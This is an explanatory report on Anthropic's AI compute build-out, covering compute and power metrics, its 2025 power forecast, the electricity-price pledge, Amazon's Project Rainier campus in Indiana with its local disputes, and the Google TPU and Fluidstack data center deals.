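# Anthropic's compute build-out: Project Rainier, the Google TPU agreement and its data center plans

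## How AI computing capacity is measured, and how much power Anthropic said it would need

Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Training these models and running them for customers takes very large numbers of specialized chips, nearly all of which Anthropic rents. Since late 2024 it has signed a series of contracts for more. Its contract with Amazon includes Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that uses Amazon's own chips, and its contract with Google is for processors called TPUs. It later signed contracts with Microsoft, SpaceX and several others. Companies announce the size of these deals in dollars, chips or gigawatts of electricity, so comparing them takes some conversion, and the gigawatt is a less precise unit than it seems.

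### Who owns the chips

In the AI industry, "compute" means the processing capacity of AI chips. AI companies mostly get it from cloud providers. Amazon, for example, designs or buys chips, installs them in servers in a building with enough power and cooling, and charges customers by the hour. A one-year rental of Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparison, cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and in the low $2s during 2024, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI finds that cloud partners own virtually all of the compute Anthropic uses. Its count includes the chips that run Claude for customers who buy it through Amazon's or Google's cloud, because Anthropic pays for those too.

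Some newer deals split up the package, and the unit tends to depend on what the seller provides. SpaceX sells a running service, so its contract is priced by the month. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the Substack commentator capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus for the price of $1.25 billion a month. TeraWulf leases space on a powered campus, so its contract is measured in megawatts, about 401 for twenty years. Another company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

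No single unit fully measures computing capacity. The amount of compute a dollar buys varies with rental prices and the type of chip. A chip count means little without the type of chip. Gigawatts have become the preferred unit in the largest announcements, probably because power takes so long to arrange and because a building's power supply stays the same when its owner replaces the chips.

### From chips to megawatts to H100-equivalents

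One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough for around a million American homes. But a gigawatt of what? IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio between the two goes by the name of peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE, and the default in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Google and 1.4 for everyone else. A gigawatt of IT power at an Amazon site therefore needs about 1.2 GW of supply. (The more familiar PUE is an average over time and usually comes out lower, since cooling works hardest on hot days. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025.)

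A data center's cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the gigawatt measures server, IT or facility power. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but typically around $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing that by 1.14, the group's allowance for IT equipment outside the AI servers, gives close to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

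Power alone doesn't determine how much computing a site can do, so Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in training, divided by the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that figure, but the H100 reaches that speed only when it can skip zeros in a fixed pattern, so Epoch AI halves it. Because H100e is based on theoretical peak speed, real workloads run below it, and memory or networking can slow some chips more than others.

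Suppose a data center has 100,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that each chip needs 871 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, and can perform at most 1,299 trillion operations per second.

- IT power: 100,000 × 871 watts = 87.1 MW
- Facility power: 87.1 MW × 1.2 = 104.5 MW
- Compute: 100,000 × (1,299 ÷ 1,979) = about 65,600 H100e

Now empty the building and refill the same 87.1 MW with Nvidia's newer GB200. Each of these processors needs 2,090 watts, so only about 41,700 fit. But each counts for 2.53 H100e, and the total rises to about 105,000. Scaled up to a full gigawatt of IT power, Epoch AI's figures work out like this:

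| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Chips per GW | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688,000 | 688,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 1,148,000 | 754,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 478,000 | 1,211,000 |

A gigawatt of newer chips usually provides more compute. The GB200, for example, draws 44% more power than the H100 but does two and a half times as much computation. The gain can be small, though. Trainium2 came out well after the H100 but does only slightly more computation per watt.

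Real sites with similar power also differ in computing capacity. Epoch AI put Amazon's Indiana campus at 910 MW of IT power in March 2026 and Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, at 946 MW in June. It put the Indiana campus's computing capacity at about 690,000 H100e in March and Colossus 2's at roughly 1.1 million at the start of July.

### *Build AI in America*

In July 2025, before most of these deals, Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, a policy paper aimed at the federal government, estimated how much power American AI would need. The estimate starts from a single training run. Developers train the largest models mostly inside single data centers, where they can link very large numbers of chips directly. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for one run in 2027 and a 5 GW data center for one in 2028, if the United States resolved its energy supply problems.

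Anthropic then extended the estimate to the handful of American companies that compete at the frontier and would want similar capacity. This gave 20 to 25 GW for frontier training by 2028, in effect 5 GW for each of four or five companies. Anthropic also cited expectations that inference, the running of finished models for users, would take roughly as much power as training, or more. That would bring the total to about 40 to 50 GW, or more.

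Anthropic's headline figure was at least 50 GW by 2028. The company based it mainly on outside forecasts and used the multiplication as a rough check. SemiAnalysis had projected 56 GW for AI in the United States. The RAND Corporation had projected 117 GW worldwide, and the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had projected 74 to 132 GW for all American data centers. Because the SemiAnalysis figure covers only IT power, not cooling, and the Berkeley range includes data centers that don't run AI, the forecasts agree on roughly 50 GW less closely than they appear to.

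The 50 GW figure covers the whole American AI industry. Anthropic's share is one 5 GW training site plus an unstated amount for inference.

Anthropic was in a hurry because a frontier data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a site opening in 2028 would need its permits by 2026, and many of those permits take years to get. New power plants were waiting four to six years for a grid connection. American companies had built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. A developer also couldn't easily avoid the grid by building a power plant next to the data center, since even the largest American nuclear plants produce at most about 4 to 4.5 GW.

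The executive branch could do most of what Anthropic asked for under its existing powers. Anthropic wanted the government to lease Defense and Energy Department land to developers, which replaces state and local zoning with a federal environmental review, and to start that review before anyone had picked a site. It also wanted the Energy Department to use its partnership powers to approve short power lines in place of state regulators. Its target for grid connections was two to three years, and it wanted utilities to connect customers sooner if those customers agreed to cut their use at peak times.

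As a last resort, Anthropic suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put national-defense needs first in the civilian market, to compel utilities to connect a training site. Anthropic conceded that this could be politically difficult. The rest of the paper covers the wider network that inference needs, with proposals for faster geothermal permits, loan guarantees for makers of electrical transformers, and training for electricians.

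### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Anthropic's single-site numbers were about right for 2027 and look much too high for 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest site running in November 2026 had about 1,037 MW of IT power. Anthropic used the term "electric capacity", which suggests facility power, so a fair comparison requires converting Epoch AI's projections from IT power to facility power using its default ratios (1.4 for SpaceX, 1.2 for Microsoft).

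| Year | Anthropic's figure for one training run | Largest site Epoch AI projects | IT power | Approximate facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 GW | Colossus 2 | 1.53 GW | 2.1 GW |
| 2028 | 5 GW | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.26 GW | 2.7 GW |

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. Even 1.4 times 2.7 GW is only 3.8 GW. The match for 2027 slightly overstates the accuracy of Anthropic's forecast, because the forecast was for a single training run and Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2, including Anthropic.

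Epoch AI includes only sites where construction has begun, so a larger one could still appear. OpenAI has announced a 3.2 GW data center in Georgia for 2028, and The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter, describes plans for 8 GW in southern Ohio with OpenAI as the only tenant. But the sites Epoch AI was following in 2025 needed 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt of facility power, so a single site seems unlikely to reach 5 GW by the end of 2028. Epoch AI and EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, jointly forecast that one training run will need more than 4 GW by 2030, as Modern Power Systems reported in *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

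The industry total has held up better, though the newer estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, finds that data center power requirements have been doubling roughly every year, and one more doubling would bring that range to 40 to 60 GW by late 2028. But Ostrovsky also projects that demand could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade. If that means the end of 2030, annual doubling would imply only 25 GW at the end of 2028. The EPRI forecast is for more than 50 GW by 2030.

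Chip sales suggest the opposite. Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power at full load. If nearly half of them are in the United States, the country had bought close to 15 GW worth by the start of 2026 and would reach 50 GW in less than two doublings. This is an upper estimate, because sold chips can sit unused for months. Anthropic's 50 GW falls between the higher and lower estimates, and is plausible for 2028 or a year or two after.

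These numbers are open to doubt because they extend an exponential trend and come from a company that wanted permits. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet complain that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigor. Anthropic's own sources support that complaint. A 2023 forecast put AI's power demand at 14 to 19 GW worldwide in 2028, and RAND's later forecast is six to eight times as high. Efficiency gains are a more specific reason for doubt. The GB200 chip does 76% more work per watt than the older H100, and with gains like that, power demand could flatten while compute keeps growing.

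EPRI and Epoch AI found that the power needed to train a leading model more than doubled every year for a decade, despite efficiency gains. Ostrovsky attributes this to the growth of the models, which uses up the savings and attracts more customers. The 5 GW site also matters less than Anthropic assumed, because a company can train one model across several data centers connected by fiber-optic cable. Money might still run out, although *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The objection does cast doubt on the date, because if a forecast assumes annual doubling and the doubling comes a year late, the actual figure will be half the forecast.

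### The electricity-price pledge

All this power has to come from grids that also serve households. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* describes two ways data centers raise other people's bills. First, utilities build new lines and substations and spread the cost over all their customers. In seven states of PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, customers are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024. Second, the extra demand raises the market price of electricity.

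On February 11, 2026, Anthropic promised to cover electricity price increases that its data centers would cause for consumers, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases*, the company will pay for 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that consumers would otherwise pay, through higher monthly electricity charges. It will "work to" bring new power generation online to match its needs. Where that generation isn't running yet, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover that increase. It is also investing in systems that cut its data centers' power use at peak times.

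The largest gap in the commitments is leased capacity. The commitments apply directly where Anthropic works with partners to develop data centers for its own workloads, but where it leases capacity in existing data centers, it is only "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. The distinction matters a lot because partners own virtually all of Anthropic's compute, but Anthropic did not name any sites in the pledge.

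Working out the price effect will be hard too. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley study in which growing demand went along with lower average retail prices at the state level, presumably because more customers were sharing the grid's fixed costs. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% between early 2025 and early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to the data center build-out. Some industry observers blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts instead. Anthropic could pay a great deal or very little depending on whose method it adopts. It has not published a formula or a deadline, or named an auditor.

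A month later, President Trump put forward broader terms in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), which called on the leading AI and cloud companies to "build, bring, or buy all of the energy needed" for their data centers and to pay its full cost "no matter what". That promise is also voluntary, and Brookings criticizes its lack of enforcement in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*.

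## Project Rainier: Amazon's Trainium cluster in Indiana, 2024 to 2026

Amazon invested in Anthropic before it built data centers for it. It put in $1.25 billion in September 2023 and had raised that to $4 billion by March 2024. In November 2024 Anthropic announced another $4 billion, for a total of $8 billion, and named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, as its primary cloud and training partner. Amazon could expect to see much of the money again. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*, expected the new $4 billion to flow back into a cluster that Amazon was building for Anthropic. (They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers.)

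Amazon (2024) announced that cluster in December as Project Rainier. It promised "hundreds of thousands" of its own Trainium2 chips and more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its current models. Gadi Hutt of Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design arm, later also gave a figure of five times when comparing Rainier with Anthropic's largest existing training cluster, according to Data Center Frontier's *Amazon’s Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale* (2025). Neither Amazon nor Hutt gave the size of the older cluster, so outsiders can't check the multiple. SemiAnalysis put Rainier at 400,000 chips.

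### From one chip to a cluster

A Trainium2 chip has eight processing cores and 96 GiB of memory. AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* lists the same peak 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses. The chip can move 2.9 terabytes per second between its memory and its cores, and this memory bandwidth is the specification that matters most for Anthropic.

Amazon puts 16 chips in a server and joins four servers into what it calls an UltraServer. The totals below come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference*. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

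| Unit | Chips | Peak 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 1.3 petaflops | 96 GiB | 2.9 TB/s |
| Server | 16 | 20.8 petaflops | 1.5 TiB | 46 TB/s |
| UltraServer | 64 | 83 petaflops | 6 TiB | 185 TB/s |

NeuronLink, a set of direct copper connections, links the chips inside the UltraServer. The 16 chips in each server form a four-by-four grid whose edges wrap around, so every chip has four neighbors. Two more links connect each chip to its counterparts in other servers. Each chip's six links together carry 640 gigabytes per second in each direction.

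Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), Amazon's version of Ethernet, connects UltraServers within and across buildings. It gives each chip only 25 gigabytes per second, about 1/26 of NeuronLink's bandwidth. Programmers therefore keep calculations that require chips to swap results constantly within a single UltraServer. They use EFA for less urgent traffic, such as combining what separate copies of a model have learned from different batches of data.

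Because the chips are directly linked, a single chip failure stops all 64 in the UltraServer from doing useful work. Patel and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic could easily use 400,000 chips for one training run. The cluster would have less raw speed than 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, and combining updates from so many chips over EFA would be hard unless Anthropic made large advances in asynchronous training, where parts of a cluster don't wait for each other.

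Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that most of Project Rainier's chips were running Claude for customers. Anthropic trained on a portion of the chips in the evenings and paused the runs during the day, when customer demand was high.

### Why Anthropic wanted a weaker chip

Trainium2 is behind Nvidia's chips on nearly every specification. *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025), compares it with the GB200. Nvidia's chip does 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, nearly four times Trainium2's 667 trillion. Its memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes per second, about 2.75 times Trainium2's 2.9.

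The analysis then accounts for the total cost of owning and running the chips. Nvidia stays ahead on cost per unit of training computation, but Trainium2 becomes highly competitive on cost per unit of memory bandwidth and on the cost of generating text.

An AI company may care more about memory bandwidth than arithmetic speed if it relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. Much of the work is generating the attempts, a word or part of a word at a time, and at each step the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again. Fast arithmetic units would be idle for much of that time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues consider Anthropic the most aggressive lab on reinforcement learning and think bandwidth limits its plans more than arithmetic does. Bandwidth matters for the same reason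 when Rainier answers customers' questions during the day, since that is the same kind of work.

This is a good explanation of the choice, but it depends on SemiAnalysis's cost model, and what Anthropic pays to rent a chip may differ from the cost of owning it. Amazon advertises 30 to 40% better price performance than the Nvidia-based servers that AWS was renting out in late 2024. SemiAnalysis still called Trainium2 "largely unproven" in September 2025 and judged EFA slower than rival networks.

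SemiAnalysis also reports that Anthropic was heavily involved in designing Trainium2, to the point that the chip was turning into a custom product for Anthropic. SemiAnalysis is the only source for this, and the companies' own statements are narrower. In 2024 Anthropic described working with Annapurna on "future generations" of Trainium and writing low-level code for the chip. When the two companies signed an agreement for up to 5 GW in April 2026, Amazon described almost daily contact between their engineers, including on the architecture of the next chips. Anthropic's effect on how Amazon packages Trainium2 is clearer. According to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), most of the chips went into 64-chip UltraServers because Anthropic's models needed the larger unit.

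### Building New Carlisle

Rainier's largest site is outside New Carlisle, about 15 miles west of South Bend, Indiana. Amazon employees toured the farmland in the spring of 2023 and the company owned it by early 2024. Satellite images show land clearing from February 2024. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* follows the campus building by building from there:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Compute (H100e) | Estimated capital cost | Basis for the date |
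|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 | $15.1 billion | Roofs complete for over five months |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 | $23.7 billion | Roofs complete for over seven months, generators look finished |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 | $34.5 billion | Time that earlier buildings took from the same stage |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | Assumed roof date plus nine months |
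| March 2028 (projected) | 1–32 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 | $72.9 billion | Time that buildings 1–16 took |

The dates are estimates, because satellite images can show a finished roof or a row of backup generators but not whether the servers inside are on. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running five months after its roof is complete, and allows extra time if the equipment around it looks unfinished. Outside confirmation that the first seven buildings were running dates only from October 2025, when the chief executive of AWS said in an interview that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. The June date may be too early, since SemiAnalysis thought in September that Amazon's Anthropic campuses looked finished from above but weren't yet earning meaningful revenue, partly because of problems assembling the Trainium systems.

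The power figures are also less direct than usual. Epoch AI normally estimates how much heat a building's cooling units can remove by counting and measuring them. That method doesn't work here because standard AWS buildings draw in outside air and have no obvious fans to count. The estimates have to rely on other evidence, such as air-quality permits, which list the backup generators a site may run and so give a rough idea of its full load. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI's figures come to about 57 MW for each of the first 16 buildings, or 910 MW in total. SemiAnalysis used 65 MW per building, or 1,040 MW in total. The difference is within Epoch AI's stated error, so both could be right.

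(The design that makes the site hard to measure also made it quick to build. Amazon used nearly the same building in Virginia in 2021.)

The cost column lists estimates rather than Amazon's actual spending. Each is the IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's standard $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $12 billion is for construction and the rest for servers and networks. Amazon promised $11 billion for the first 16 buildings, a third of Epoch AI's estimate. But the construction share of that estimate is also about $11 billion, so Amazon's figure may leave out the chips.

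The 2028 projection bases its power figure on an air permit filed in May 2026 and assumes Trainium3, which has almost twice the 8-bit speed of Trainium2. Epoch AI's numbers imply that buildings 17 and 18 also use Trainium3, since they add about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with 754 for the first 16, although its summary of the site mentions only Trainium2. The March 2028 date is the weakest part of the projection, because Epoch AI counts 22 months from May 2026, when it says foundations were visible, but its entry for June 3 describes the same land as bare, with no foundations. If the June entry is right, March 2028 is probably too early.

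### A million chips, and where they were

How many chips do the first 16 buildings hold? Epoch AI gives 686,000 H100e. Converting that with the 8-bit speeds of the H100 and Trainium2 gives:

- 686,000 × 1,979 ÷ 1,299 = about 1,045,000 Trainium2 chips

Dividing 910 MW by Epoch AI's 871 watts per chip gives the same answer, but this isn't an independent check because Epoch AI derives compute from power. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 48 kilowatts per UltraServer, or 750 watts per chip, provides a better check. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other IT equipment brings it to 855 watts per chip.

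On October 29, 2025, Amazon said Rainier was fully operational with "nearly half a million" chips, and that it expected Claude to be on more than one million by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle site had about 718,000 chips in December 2025, equivalent to 471,000 Nvidia H100s, and did not reach one million until March 2026.

Amazon's promise covered the chips Claude uses anywhere, so that doesn't mean Amazon broke it. SemiAnalysis had counted three AWS campuses for Anthropic with a combined IT capacity of over 1.3 GW, enough for about 1.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon reported in February 2026 that 1.4 million had "landed" across all customers, though some of those may not have been switched on, and it still gave Rainier's count as "500,000+". Amazon now says on its launch page that Claude uses more than a million chips, and Albergotti reported that Claude had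 already reached a million on launch day, two months earlier than promised. The total is plausible, but no outside count confirms it or the date it was reached.

The accounts also differ on where the first 500,000 chips were. The AWS chief executive put them in Indiana. Amazon said in its launch statement that Rainier was spread across multiple data centers in the United States, and called the county that includes New Carlisle "one of the Project Rainier sites". Albergotti, citing a person familiar with the matter, named Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi.

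These accounts are consistent if the first half million chips went to New Carlisle and much of the second half million went elsewhere. Epoch AI's figure of 398 MW for the first seven buildings works out to about 457,000 chips, or "nearly half a million", while Albergotti's three states refer to the full million. So Rainier is a multi-state project that most likely began with one campus.

The 1,037 MW of IT power running at New Carlisle in October 2026 needs about 1.2 GW of facility power, roughly half of what press reports suggest. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025), for example, gives up to 2.2 GW for the full site of 30 buildings, which is almost certainly facility power at completion. Thirty buildings at SemiAnalysis's 65 MW each, plus 13% for cooling and losses, come to 2.2 GW. Epoch AI's 1,925 MW of IT power for 32 buildings comes to 2.2 GW with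 the same overhead, or 2.3 GW with Epoch AI's usual 20%.

### Objections in St. Joseph County

The strongest local complaints are about groundwater. InkFreeNews' *Amazon, GM Projects In St. Joseph Raise Groundwater Concerns* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the state was investigating whether construction had affected three residential wells near the Amazon site and a General Motors plant. The next phase would involve far more pumping. WVPE (2026), a local radio station, reported that Amazon had asked the county for permission to pump 35 million gallons a day from the aquifer for 546 days to lay the foundations of its next buildings. At least 50 residents came to the meeting on the request. If pumping had started that week, in March 2026, it would have lasted until the end of August 2027, which is another reason to doubt that all the new buildings will be running by March 2028.

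Amazon has replied that it is studying the effects on the aquifer. It also says the finished buildings use no water for cooling from October to March, and use it for only a few hours on an average day in the other months. AWS (2026) reports total withdrawals in Indiana of 24.2 million gallons for 2025. These figures cover operations, but the farmers are objecting to the pumping during construction, which at the rate Amazon requested would exceed that annual total in a single day.

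The objectors have had more effect on Amazon's plans for wetlands. Amazon first applied to fill nearly 10 acres and to compensate by buying credits from a state program that restores wetlands elsewhere. More than 100 people spoke or gathered against the plan in April 2025, and the Hoosier Environmental Council (2025) argued that the state program was failing to replace the wetlands Indiana loses. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management (IDEM) found that construction had damaged wetlands without authorization. ABC57's *Citation for New Carlisle’s Amazon data center raises environmental concerns* reports that IDEM ordered Amazon to stop work in state waters and that Amazon withdrew the application.

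Amazon said it was revising the design to do less damage, and the new request is about half the size. It covers 4.94 acres of wetland and 3,986 feet of streams, according to ABC57's *Public voices concerns as Amazon seeks permit to impact wetlands*. IDEM (2026) opened the request to public comment in June. Residents urged the state to refuse this one too, because of the earlier violation.

Residents also ask who will pay for the power. Governor Mike Braun has said that Amazon will "pay for every cent of their new power", but The Indiana Citizen notes that he was talking about another Amazon project in the area, a $15 billion plan that Amazon says will add 2.4 GW at new sites. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's electricity-price pledge covers New Carlisle, since Amazon owns the campus and the pledge is vague about leased capacity.

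Indiana gave Amazon a 50-year sales tax break that the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, values at up to $4 billion, and county tax breaks could save the company another $4 billion over 35 years, according to a New York Times article in The San Juan Daily Star. In return, Indiana expects at least 1,000 new jobs and the largest planned capital investment in its history, according to the state development agency's *Gov. Holcomb announces Amazon Web Services plans to invest $11B* (IEDC, 2024). If the tax breaks reach their full estimated value and Amazon creates only 1,000 jobs, each job will cost the public $8 million.

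## The agreements of October and November 2025: Google, Fluidstack, and Microsoft with Nvidia

Six days before Amazon declared Project Rainier fully operational, Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to a million TPUs, a different kind of chip from those in Rainier. Within four weeks it announced two more deals, one with the data center company Fluidstack and one with Microsoft and Nvidia. The three headline figures can't meaningfully be added together because they measure different things and partly cover the same capacity.

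### Google: up to a million TPUs

On October 23, 2025, Anthropic said it planned to use "up to one million TPUs" in an expansion "worth tens of billions of dollars". It expected this to bring "well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026". TPUs (tensor processing units) are AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom and had until then used mostly for its own work. Google Cloud (2025) repeated the figures and included the usual warning that the plans might not be carried out. Neither company gave a minimum number of chips, a contract length or a location.

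The current TPU at the time was the seventh-generation Ironwood. Its peak 8-bit speed is 4.6 petaflops, according to Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, which makes one chip worth 2.32 H100e. The GB200 is slightly faster, at 2.53 H100e, but Ironwood uses less power. Site estimates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* imply about 1,670 watts of IT power per Ironwood chip. A gigawatt of IT power therefore runs about 600,000 Ironwoods, or 1.39 million H100e, compared with 1.21 million for the GB200 and 0.75 million for Trainium2.

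By the same arithmetic, a million Ironwoods need about 1.67 GW of IT power, which is consistent with "well over a gigawatt". They also do about 3.5 times as much computation as a million Trainium2 chips, so Anthropic's two deals for a million chips each provide very different amounts of computing power.

Google's way of linking the chips is more unusual than the chip itself. *TPUv7*, another SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), describes it in detail. Each rack holds 64 chips, which form a cube four chips long on each side. Every chip connects directly to six neighbors, two along each dimension. When a neighbor is outside the cube, the link leaves the rack through an optical fiber and enters an optical circuit switch, which redirects light from one fiber to another. The switch can connect the link to the opposite face of the same cube or to a different cube. Joining 144 cubes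 this way makes a pod of 9,216 chips.

Amazon's UltraServer links 64 chips this closely and Nvidia's equivalent links 72, so TPUs let programmers spread calculations that need constant communication between chips across far more of them. If a chip fails, Google's software can drop its cube and connect another from elsewhere in the building. The full pod is more a theoretical limit than a working size, though. In late 2025 Google supported groups of up to 2,048 chips, and failures interrupt larger groups more often. A separate network can join 16 pods, or about 147,000 chips.

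### Who sells the million chips

Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of the chips and rent the other 600,000. Broadcom would sell the 400,000 as finished racks, worth about $10 billion, for use in buildings outside Google's network. Google Cloud would rent out the rest under a contract that Patel and colleagues estimated at $42 billion. They think that in the third quarter of 2025 this contract accounted for most of the $49 billion rise in Google Cloud's backlog, which is contracted revenue it hasn't yet earned. If so, Anthropic signed at least three weeks before the announcement.

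Broadcom confirmed the purchases on its December 2025 earnings call. Chief executive Hock Tan said that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of Ironwood racks in one quarter and $11 billion more in the next, for delivery in late 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Custom AI processors mean Broadcom printed money in Q4*. Tan's account contradicts Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory*, which described Anthropic as operating entirely within Google Cloud.

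The second order is hard to reconcile with the total of one million chips. SemiAnalysis's figures imply a price of $25,000 per chip, so $21 billion would buy 840,000. Adding the rented chips gives more than 1.4 million. Nine months after Tan's disclosure, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) still gave the split as "around 400k+" bought and "600k+" rented. Either the actual numbers are well above those figures, or the racks cost more than SemiAnalysis first thought.

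### What a gigawatt costs to rent

How much computing does "tens of billions" buy? A rough answer starts with what it costs a provider to run a gigawatt of facility power, filled with Nvidia chips, for a year:

- Servers and network: $30–35 billion over about five years, or $6–7 billion a year
- Buildings, cooling and power equipment: $10–15 billion over 10 to 15 years, or $1–2 billion a year with interest
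- Electricity and maintenance: $2–2.5 billion a year

That comes to about $9–11 billion. Adding a modest profit for the provider brings the customer's price to about $10–12 billion a year. At that price, $20 billion covers about two years of renting a gigawatt, and a five-year contract costs $50–60 billion.

TPUs seem to be cheaper. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays Google $1.60 per chip per hour:

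- One year: 600,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $1.60 = $8.4 billion
- Five years: $42 billion

These 600,000 chips need about 1 GW of IT power, or 1.2 GW of facility power with Epoch AI's usual overhead for Google. Anthropic would therefore be paying about $7 billion per gigawatt-year, 30 to 42% below the Nvidia price. This is an outside estimate of a private contract, and SemiAnalysis places it at the low end of the TPU prices it has heard. A large discount is plausible because Anthropic was buying in huge volume and could help Google improve the chips and their software.

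### Fluidstack: $50 billion for data centers

On November 12, Anthropic (2025) announced "a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure". Fluidstack would build data centers in Texas and New York for Anthropic's workloads, "with more sites to come", and open them "throughout 2026". Anthropic expected the project to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. It did not name specific sites, give their power capacity, or say when the spending would end. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called the project the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through a cloud company.

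The "direct" arrangement still involves many other companies. Patel and colleagues name two bitcoin miners, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, as suppliers of the buildings. Miners were attractive partners because they already had large power connections. Fluidstack leases the space, installs and tests the servers, and does the hands-on maintenance. SemiAnalysis originally expected Anthropic to own the TPUs, but Epoch AI lists AI XPV Platform as the owner of those at the New York site. This is probably the financing vehicle that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes as raising about $36 billion in debt to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. A good part of Anthropic's investment may therefore be lease payments.

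Google guarantees Fluidstack's leases, promising to step in if Fluidstack can't pay. Landlords face the risk that Fluidstack will stop paying once its chips are obsolete. The chips are useful for only four or five years, while the building takes about eight years to pay for itself and a large data center lease runs for 15 years or more. Lockwood gives the guarantee at Abernathy, Texas, as $1.3 billion and also lists guarantees in New York and Louisiana. The arrangement gets Google's TPUs into buildings sooner, since Google's own contract process with a new data center supplier can take up to three years, according to Patel and colleagues.

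Four likely sites have come to light. The figures for Lake Mariner below are Epoch AI's, and the rest are Lockwood's.

| Site | Location | IT power | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Barker, New York | 378 MW | First building May 2026, second projected for October 2026, third for March 2027 |
| Abernathy | Abernathy, Texas | 168 MW | Second half of 2026 |
| Barber Lake | Colorado City, Texas | 168 MW | |
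| River Bend | West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana | 245 MW at first | First data hall in the second quarter of 2027 |

Lockwood treats River Bend's link to Anthropic as confirmed, but Lake Mariner's and Abernathy's links as speculation. The case for Lake Mariner has strengthened since Epoch AI examined the site and named Anthropic as its likely user.

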